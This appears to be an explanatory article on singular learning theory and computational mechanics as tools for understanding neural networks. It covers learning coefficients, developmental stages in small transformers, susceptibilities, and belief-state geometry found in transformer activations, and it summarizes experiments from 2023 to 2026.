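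For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Only the product matters, so the settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−1, −6) all multiply the input by six, and the weights can move along a curve without changing any output. The best settings of a network form something more like a valley floor than the single point at the bottom of a bowl that classical statistics assumes. The shape of the valley matters as well as its depth.

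### The learning coefficient

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss, the error that training reduces, is lowest at w = 0. If the loss is w², it is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. For ε = 0.0001, that range is 0.02 wide. If the loss is w⁴, the range for the same ε is 0.2 wide, ten times as wide.

The learning coefficient λ is the exponent that relates the volume of low-loss settings to ε. In the simplest case, for small ε,

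volume ∝ ε^λ

λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss is (u + v)², λ is only 1/2 for the two weights together, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the loss. A model with d weights has λ = d/2 if the data determine all of them. One can also read λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error is halved.

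The coefficient matters because of its role in Bayesian learning, which starts with a spread of probability over all possible weights and shifts it toward settings that predict the data well. After n examples, the probability of a region of settings depends on its free energy F:

F = −ln ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n

Here L is the loss, φ is the starting probability, w* is the best setting in the region, and the approximation leaves out smaller terms. A lower free energy means a higher probability. If φ is constant and the loss is w², the integral is proportional to n^(−1/2), so its negative logarithm grows as ½ ln n. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the integral is proportional to n^(−1/4), which gives ¼ ln n.

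The formula implies a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 5. After 500 examples their free energies are about 62 and 71, so Bayesian learning favors the simple solution. After 2,000 examples they are about 215 and 198, so Bayesian learning favors the complicated one. The switch, at about 1,040 examples, is called a phase transition. If two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning favors the one with the lower λ by a factor of roughly n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1/2, that factor is 100.

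### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version of λ for the neighborhood of one trained network and a way to estimate it by sampling. A program starts at the trained weights w* and repeatedly makes three small changes: a step that lowers the loss on a batch of data, a pull back toward w*, and a random nudge. It records the loss as it goes, and the estimate is

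λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where β = 1/ln n. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the nudges do little damage and the estimate is low. When the loss is w² and the pull is weak, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, as it should be. For w⁴ it is 1/4.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, whose layers only take weighted sums and whose exact coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. For ordinary networks the true values are unknown, so researchers can only compare estimates with each other. In one image classifier, larger training steps and smaller batches gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

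*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that the method's sampler is not guaranteed to converge, and that tuning it is demanding when the true coefficient is unknown.

### Phase transitions in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network small enough for exact calculations. The network compresses six features, only one of which is present at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. It represents features as directions in a plane, and the main solutions are regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the six features, while a hexagon represents all six.

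| Solution | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The hexagon's coefficient is 1.5 higher because it pins down three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2. From the free-energy formula, Chen and colleagues predicted that Bayesian learning should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. They then sampled from the Bayesian distribution, which could have contradicted the prediction, and found the switch between 600 and 700.

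They then trained the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which works in small steps. The loss fell in stages, with plateaus at the values they had calculated for various polygons, and the estimated coefficient tended to rise as the loss fell. But they never saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon during training. The precise prediction was therefore right about Bayesian learning but did not carry over to SGD.

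### Developmental stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to a language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated the coefficient throughout training and marked a boundary wherever its curve leveled off, which gave five stages. They then looked for changes in the model that coincided with the stages.

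| Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts using word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads start to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head continues repeated patterns. For example, if "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Potter". An induction head relies on heads in the layer below that track the previous token, and together they form the induction circuit.

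The theory gave Hoogland and colleagues a rule for placing the boundaries between stages and a reason to expect those boundaries to be meaningful. It did not imply what the model would learn in each stage. They worked that out afterward, using measures chosen partly because earlier research had shown that such models form induction heads. With enough measures to choose from, some are likely to change during any long stretch of training, so a change within a given stage could be a coincidence. The stages were similar when they repeated the training from other random starting weights, which makes coincidence less likely.

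A second network, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. It also developed in five stages. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them, and later became worse at handling unusually large inputs. The coefficient fell sharply during this later period, as it did in the language model's third stage. In the usual account of phase transitions, the coefficient rises. A fall at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. In the smaller network, the coefficient may have fallen partly because many weights in the final layers shrank to zero, so other weights stopped mattering.

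### Specialization of attention heads

A coefficient for the whole network can't show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated a separate coefficient for each of the 16 attention heads in the same kind of language model, by varying only that head's weights. They trust the ranking of the heads more than the coefficients' exact values.

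The curves for different heads started out similar and then separated into groups that matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had classified by other means. In the second layer, heads that memorized many token sequences had high coefficients, and heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, had low ones. Wang and colleagues say this relation was not obvious in advance.

They did predict what would happen when they measured the loss on computer code instead of general text. Code repeats names and syntax, so they expected the coefficients of induction heads to rise. They expected lower coefficients for heads that had memorized sequences uncommon in code. Both predictions were correct.

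Two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that this head would specialize in patterns common in code. They removed each head in turn and looked at which of the network's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these tended to involve punctuation and special characters. The researchers needed their own knowledge of code to predict the head's specialty, but they could use the coefficient to choose which head to examine.

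### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measured how each head responds to particular pieces of text. They used the same kind of sampling to vary one head's weights, and recorded both the overall loss and the loss on one token in its context. The head's susceptibility to that token is

χ = −Cov(change in overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose that whenever a change to a head raises the overall loss, it raises the loss on "Potter" even more. The susceptibility is then negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict "Potter". A positive value suggests that the head works against that prediction. The same number also approximates how the head would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that text.

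Baker and colleagues made a table of susceptibilities for many tokens and all 16 heads, and looked for the main patterns in it. The largest pattern separated word beginnings from word endings. The second separated the induction circuit from the other heads in all four training runs they examined, though it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in either layer. Researchers already knew about this circuit, so the experiment tested whether the method could recover it.

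Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, then looked for unknown structure in the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M. They argued from the mathematics that tokens which follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities, and so form clusters. Among 780,000 tokens in context they found 510 interpretable clusters, such as the exponent 2 in formulas and commas in lists of email addresses. The theory gave a reason to expect clusters, but the researchers identified and described them afterward. About half the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model, and the clusters remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

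*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) makes the clearest predictions about training. It uses susceptibilities in reverse to calculate which changes to the training data should produce a chosen change in the network. In a 3-million-parameter model, giving the identified tokens more weight made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming.

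In their other main experiment, Wang and Murfet trained networks on strings of brackets. A network can learn to check that the brackets are properly nested, or only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The string ")(" passes the second test but fails the first. If the training data contain no such strings, both rules work perfectly, and the theory implies that Bayesian learning prefers the rule with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would raise one rule's coefficient relative to the other's, changed the data accordingly, and retrained. The proportion of networks that learned each rule shifted as intended.

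### A test in a billion-parameter model

Most of these experiments used small networks and were run by people who had helped develop the theory's methods. Ji, Wang and Sun ran a more independent test on Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They used interventions to identify 26 components that help the model close brackets correctly. They then measured the shape of the loss around all 144 of the model's attention heads and larger processing blocks, at 154 points during training.

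One prediction was that changes in how steeply the loss curves around a component would track changes in how much the model's predictions worsen when that component is removed. The median correlation was 0.51, but replacing each component's own removal effect with the typical component's only lowered it to 0.50. Most of the relationship therefore reflects a trend across the whole model, although 82% of components showed some additional link of their own.

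They also predicted that measurements of single components would miss the effects that components have together. Eight heads in the first layer share a task, so removing any one of them does little harm. The sum of their curvatures correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71), but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). A measure of how pairs of components interact had a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.16 with the extra effect of removing both, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

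At the end of training, the ranking of components by estimated coefficient correlated fairly well (0.64) with their ranking by the effect of removing them. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the responsible components.

Their results also raise doubts about what earlier estimates measured. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the predictions it was supposed to preserve. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples within a region where predictions stayed the same, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. Correcting for departures from a quadratic typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%. So the difference between w² and w⁴, which distinguishes the theory from older measures of curvature, hardly mattered. The estimate also kept growing as they changed the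 sampling settings to count ever-flatter directions. Researchers can still use such estimates to compare components, but it's unclear how close the estimates are to the coefficient in Watanabe's formula.

### Bayesian learning and local learning

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell say they think the mind-first approach probably needs singular learning theory, or something like it, because the theory gives the right mental picture of what it means for a network to learn something. One commenter replied that this is probably wrong, because the theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner evaluates every possible setting of the weights on all the data, while SGD uses only the loss near its current position. A solution may have low loss and a low learning coefficient but be almost impossible to reach by small steps.

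The commenter's example was a mechanism with 1,000 parts that does nothing useful until all are in place. A local method has to find it by chance, which takes on the order of e^(1000c) steps for some constant c. If the mechanism can be built in chunks of 50 parts, each of which lowers the loss a little, each chunk takes about e^(50c) steps. With c = 0.1, finding the whole mechanism at once takes about 10⁴³ steps, while building all 20 chunks takes about 3,000. On this view, what a network can learn depends mainly on the paths between valleys, while the learning coefficient describes the valleys themselves. The commenter had not worked this out mathematically or tested it.

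Supporters of the theory acknowledge the gap between Bayesian learning and the way people train networks. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning only as the best-understood way for such models to learn. Hoogland and colleagues call the connection between the two an analogy, and Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis.

Chen and colleagues propose a limited connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, a Bayesian phase transition exists between the same two. A Bayesian transition need not occur in training, because a barrier may stop SGD from making a switch that a Bayesian learner would make. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they saw in the toy model, and was inconclusive for those two. But the hypothesis is hard to use for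 prediction because it does not specify which Bayesian transitions will occur in training.

The experiments with altered data answer the objection better. Wang and Murfet used the Bayesian theory to calculate how to change the data, trained the networks with ordinary methods, and got the effects they intended. The theory can therefore be a useful guide to SGD, at least in small networks where training can reach both solutions. The objection also matters less for measurement, because the shape of the loss around a trained network is a property of that network, however it was trained.

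### What the coefficient leaves out

Singular learning theory gives a reason why a learner might learn one solution rather than another when both predict equally well, which the theory of natural latents does not. Natural latents are defined by mediation and redundancy, which are properties of variables and data and don't depend on how hard a summary is to learn. Researchers can also follow the quantities relevant to singular learning theory during training.

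The learning coefficient is a single number that measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Two networks could have the same coefficient while one represents the energy of a gas and the other represents something unrelated. Susceptibilities are more informative because they link parts of a network to patterns in its data. But so far those are mostly patterns in text, such as where a sentence ends, and researchers still have to work out what each one means. How a network represents its environment therefore remains an open question, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

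The two theories could be connected if networks that use natural latents had lower learning coefficients than equally accurate networks that don't. Bayesian learning would then favor natural latents, which would help explain why different learners arrive at the same abstractions. One could test this in much the same way that Wang and Murfet compared the two bracket rules, using data with a known natural latent and two solutions that predict equally well, only one of which uses the latent. None of the experiments so far has made that comparison.

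## Computational mechanics and belief states in transformers

Computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, comes closer than singular learning theory to explaining how a network represents its environment. In computational mechanics, a predictor has to distinguish two pasts if they give any possible future different probabilities, and it can forget everything else about the past.

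Researchers usually model the source of the data as a hidden Markov model. At each step, the model emits a token and then stays in its hidden state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. To predict as well as possible, the observer has to track a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, and update it with each token.

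Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. At each step, it emits its current state's label with probability 0.8 and the other label with probability 0.2, then stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts at even odds and sees the label A should raise the probability of state A to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The process may then switch, so the probability of state A at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

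| Tokens seen | Probability of state A when the last token appeared | Probability of state A at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| A, A | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| A, B | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| B, A | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The order of the tokens matters because recent tokens are better evidence about the current state. Even a long run of As never raises the belief for the next step above 0.87, since the process could have just switched.

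In general, if b(i) is the current probability of state i, and T(i, j, x) is the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j, the new belief is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) × T(i, j, x) / P(x)

where P(x) is the total probability of seeing x. A belief state mediates between the past and the future, as a natural latent must, but it usually fails redundancy because the future alone doesn't reveal it.

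### The geometry of beliefs

With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line, and with three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each token moves the point by its own fixed rule, so the set of beliefs an observer can reach is made up of smaller, distorted copies of itself, one for each token. Such sets are often fractals.

In the example, the two copies overlap. If each state emitted its own label 95% of the time instead of 80%, the copies would separate. The belief would then be between 0.65 and 0.90 after an A, and between 0.10 and 0.35 after a B. A gap would divide each of these bands into two pieces according to the token before last, and those pieces would have gaps of their own.

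A network trained to predict the tokens is not given the hidden states, but predicting as well as possible requires the information in the belief state. The hypothesis is that a linear map (weighted sums of the activations, plus constants) can recover the belief for every input, along with the fractal that the beliefs form. Researchers who know the process can calculate this fractal before they train the network.

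### The 2024 experiment

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, and in their network it had 64 numbers per position. They ran every possible input through the trained network, recorded the final layer's activations, and calculated the correct belief for each input. They then used linear regression to predict the beliefs from the activations.

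The mapped activations formed a recognizable copy of the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical distance of about 0.02 in a triangle whose corners are 1.4 apart.

A regression with 64 inputs might fit almost any shape, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, the error was similar. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions improved.

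Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that the fractal is less surprising than it looks, because the beliefs of any accurate observer of this process form that shape. Finding it means only that the network represents the probabilities linearly. In Mess3, as in the two-state example, one can also calculate the belief from the next-token probabilities, which the network has to output anyway.

In a second process, different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a good predictor has to remember the first bit to work out the third. The process has five hidden states, but an observer who doesn't know where the cycle started can have 36 different beliefs about which state it is in.

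Shai and colleagues compared the distances between beliefs in the network's representation with the true distances between those beliefs and with the distances between their next-token predictions. The true distances explained 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95), and the next-token distances explained 31%. The network had therefore kept distinctions that affect only later tokens. No single layer contained the full geometry, and the researchers could recover it only by combining all the layers. The final layer can drop any distinction that doesn't affect the next token.

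A network can also predict perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the three-bit task perfectly, but its beliefs were not linearly readable. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some data, the input to a next-token predictor's output stage need not be a belief state. So good prediction alone does not guarantee the linear geometry found in trained networks.

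### How attention limits belief updates

An ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time, starting from the previous belief. A transformer's attention layer handles all positions at once, adding up contributions from earlier tokens. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out that such a layer could instead start from the belief an observer has before seeing any tokens and add the correction each token would justify on its own.

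Adding a separate correction for each observation overstates repeated evidence. In the two-state example, the latest A justifies a correction of 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24. An A one step earlier justifies 0.8 times as much, or 0.192, because the process may have switched states since. After two As, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.192 ≈ 0.93, while the correct belief is 0.84. After three As, the sum is 1.09, which is too large to be a probability.

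Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and found two different fractals in the activations. Just after attention, the activations matched the sum of separate corrections, at least when the tokens were moderately informative about the hidden state. The second half of the layer, which processes each position separately, then transformed this shape into the correct belief geometry.

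The theory also accounts for how attention varies with distance. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the influence of a token n places back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. For x = 0.15, each step back multiplies this influence by 0.55. The network's attention weights followed this pattern. The researchers noticed the decay first and then derived the rest of the theory from it, so this match is weaker evidence than the further relations they derived.

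One further result concerns processes that switch often. When x is above 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's influence should alternate between positive and negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head can't produce this pattern, but two heads with opposing effects can. As expected, networks with one head represented the geometry incompletely and made worse predictions, while networks with two heads converged on the predicted solution.

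### Processes with several parts

The number of dimensions needed to represent a belief can grow quickly. If the world consists of five independent processes with three hidden states each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combined states, and representing a belief over all of them takes 242 numbers. An observer who tracks each process separately needs only two numbers per process, or ten in total.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns separate beliefs or a joint belief. They ran five such processes in parallel and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in the data showed that there were five parts. Before training, covering 95% of the variation in activations took about 100 dimensions. After training, it took 11, compared with predictions of 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a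 joint belief. Each process also had its own two-dimensional subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others.

They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell whether a token is genuine, and a genuine token carries information about all five processes, so beliefs about the processes become correlated. Keeping those beliefs separate now loses information. The networks still came to use roughly ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and used more later if the noise was strong enough. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias toward dividing the world into parts, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate.

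In *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), the parts are two agents that respond to each other. A linear map recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers overwrote the belief about one agent with the belief from a different history, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the altered belief. This didn't work for every process they tried.

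Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of tokens can be described as two agents in feedback. Since such a process can always be divided into parts, the useful question is whether the division reduces the number of dimensions needed to represent beliefs. A coarser record of what the agents do can eliminate this reduction, because beliefs about one agent can then no longer be separated from beliefs about the other. This could be a problem for language models, since text is a very coarse record of the world.

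Language models are trained on data from many sources. In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai studied a simple version of this by training transformers on sequences that each came from one of two Mess3 processes. An observer has to infer both which process is running and its current state. In the predicted geometry, each process has its own fractal, which grows or shrinks with the probability that this process is the source. A linear map recovered these beliefs with an R² of about 0.985 in the trained network and about 0.45 in an untrained one, so a moderate score is weak evidence that a network has learned to track beliefs.

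### Tests on language models

All these networks were trained on artificial data. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, used six language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, trained on ordinary data. They gave these models 20,000-token sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. Each sequence used only two or three distinct letters, and the language models had to infer the process from the sequence itself.

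For each process, the best linear probe recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Some of this accuracy had little to do with tracking the hidden state. With sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before, probes still recovered beliefs based on the recent letters surprisingly well for three of the four families of processes. But for most processes, the score was higher on the real sequences, and the size of the difference roughly followed the theory. In two families, the activations also contained more information about beliefs than the next-token probabilities did.

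Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief. The model's predictions shifted to match the inserted belief, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect. Because a belief determines the next-token probabilities, the edit may have worked only by changing those probabilities. Whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions is unresolved.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports similar results for two kinds of process. In one, the hidden state changes slowly and the tokens are noisy, so a good predictor has to combine evidence over many tokens. In the other, the state changes quickly and recent tokens are nearly enough to predict well. Editing the activations steered the output in both.

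Evidence for separate parts is weaker in text made of ordinary sentences. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. They tested whether ten language models represented the number of sentences since the last switch of each kind.

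A probe identified the time since the last language switch with 90% accuracy. Removing that variable's two-dimensional plane lowered accuracy to 43%, not far above the 33% expected by chance, while removing the plane for the topic lowered it only to 89%. The two variables were therefore largely separate, although the average angle between their planes was 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated planes. Moving the activations along the language plane changed the probe's output but had no consistent effect on the text the models then predicted, so the probe may be reading information that the models don't use in that form.

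### A hidden process planted in text

In each of these experiments, the researchers chose the hidden variables, so they could calculate the correct answer for every input and fit a map to it. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, because its hidden states are unknown. More than one hidden Markov model can also generate the same data, although the theory picks out a minimal one. The experiments therefore show that networks represent a latent variable when good prediction requires it, but not which latent variables a network uses for the real world.

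Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary writing but with a known latent variable. A language model generated documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbors on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on about 100 million tokens of the resulting text.

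A linear map recovered the beliefs of an ideal observer with an R² of 0.49, far below the scores on artificial data. A control network scored 0.41 on the same documents after training on text that used the same eight directions but could jump from one to any other, not only to its neighbors. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the directions, and only about 0.08 from knowing how they follow one another. Before the first switch in each document, when knowledge of the ring can't help, the two networks did equally well, as the theory implies.

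The network also arranged the eight states in the order of the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only tokens before the first switch so that neighboring states could not affect the averages, and fitted a circle to them. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true one fitted best. In the control networks, that order fitted no better than a typical one. This suggests that the circle of weekdays other researchers found in language models could arise because states that tend to follow each other in the data end up near each other.

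### Running the experiment in reverse

Soon after the 2024 result appeared, Wentworth and Lorell proposed the reverse approach. Researchers would search the activations of a network trained on real-world data for sets that contain shrunken copies of themselves. The way the copies fit together would show how the network updates its beliefs with each input. From that, researchers could infer how the latent variables relate to the input, and eventually what those variables represent in the world. If it worked, researchers could find a network's abstractions without guessing them first.

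Wentworth and Lorell expected it to be difficult. Even in the small network, the fractal was so noisy that someone who didn't already know the answer would have trouble spotting it, and a real network has far more dimensions and many latent variables at once. One reader also asked whether a network short of space would store full distributions, since it could keep only the most likely value and a measure of spread. The 2026 results on processes with several parts reduce this concern, because storing a separate belief about each part takes little space, but those processes had only a few states each.

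The closest attempt is *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026). Levinson searched one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B for groups of sparse autoencoder features whose combined activity on ordinary web text forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. On a small network with five known hidden processes, the method found all five without any prior information about them, with an average R² of 0.61.

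In Gemma, it found 13 candidates. A set of features can form a triangle without encoding a mixture of states, for instance if each feature covers one region of it. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed near the corners, in the interior, or both, while none of three randomly assembled groups passed in either place. Passing is still modest evidence for a belief state, because two or three numbers can predict better than one without being probabilities.

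Only one candidate also had some support from interventions. Its corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text. Pushing the activations toward a corner produced matching text 42% of the time, compared with 15% to 36% for the random groups. But the language model used as a judge could hardly recognize the second-person corner even in unedited text. The candidate also lost its predictive advantage inside the triangle, where a belief divided between several states should be most useful.

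Levinson calls the results preliminary and says they don't confirm that Gemma tracks belief states. The search covered only part of the proposal. It looked for triangles and similar shapes, but not for copies of a shape within itself or for the rule that moves a point when a new token arrives. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have recovered an unknown latent variable from a network trained on real data the way Wentworth and Lorell described.
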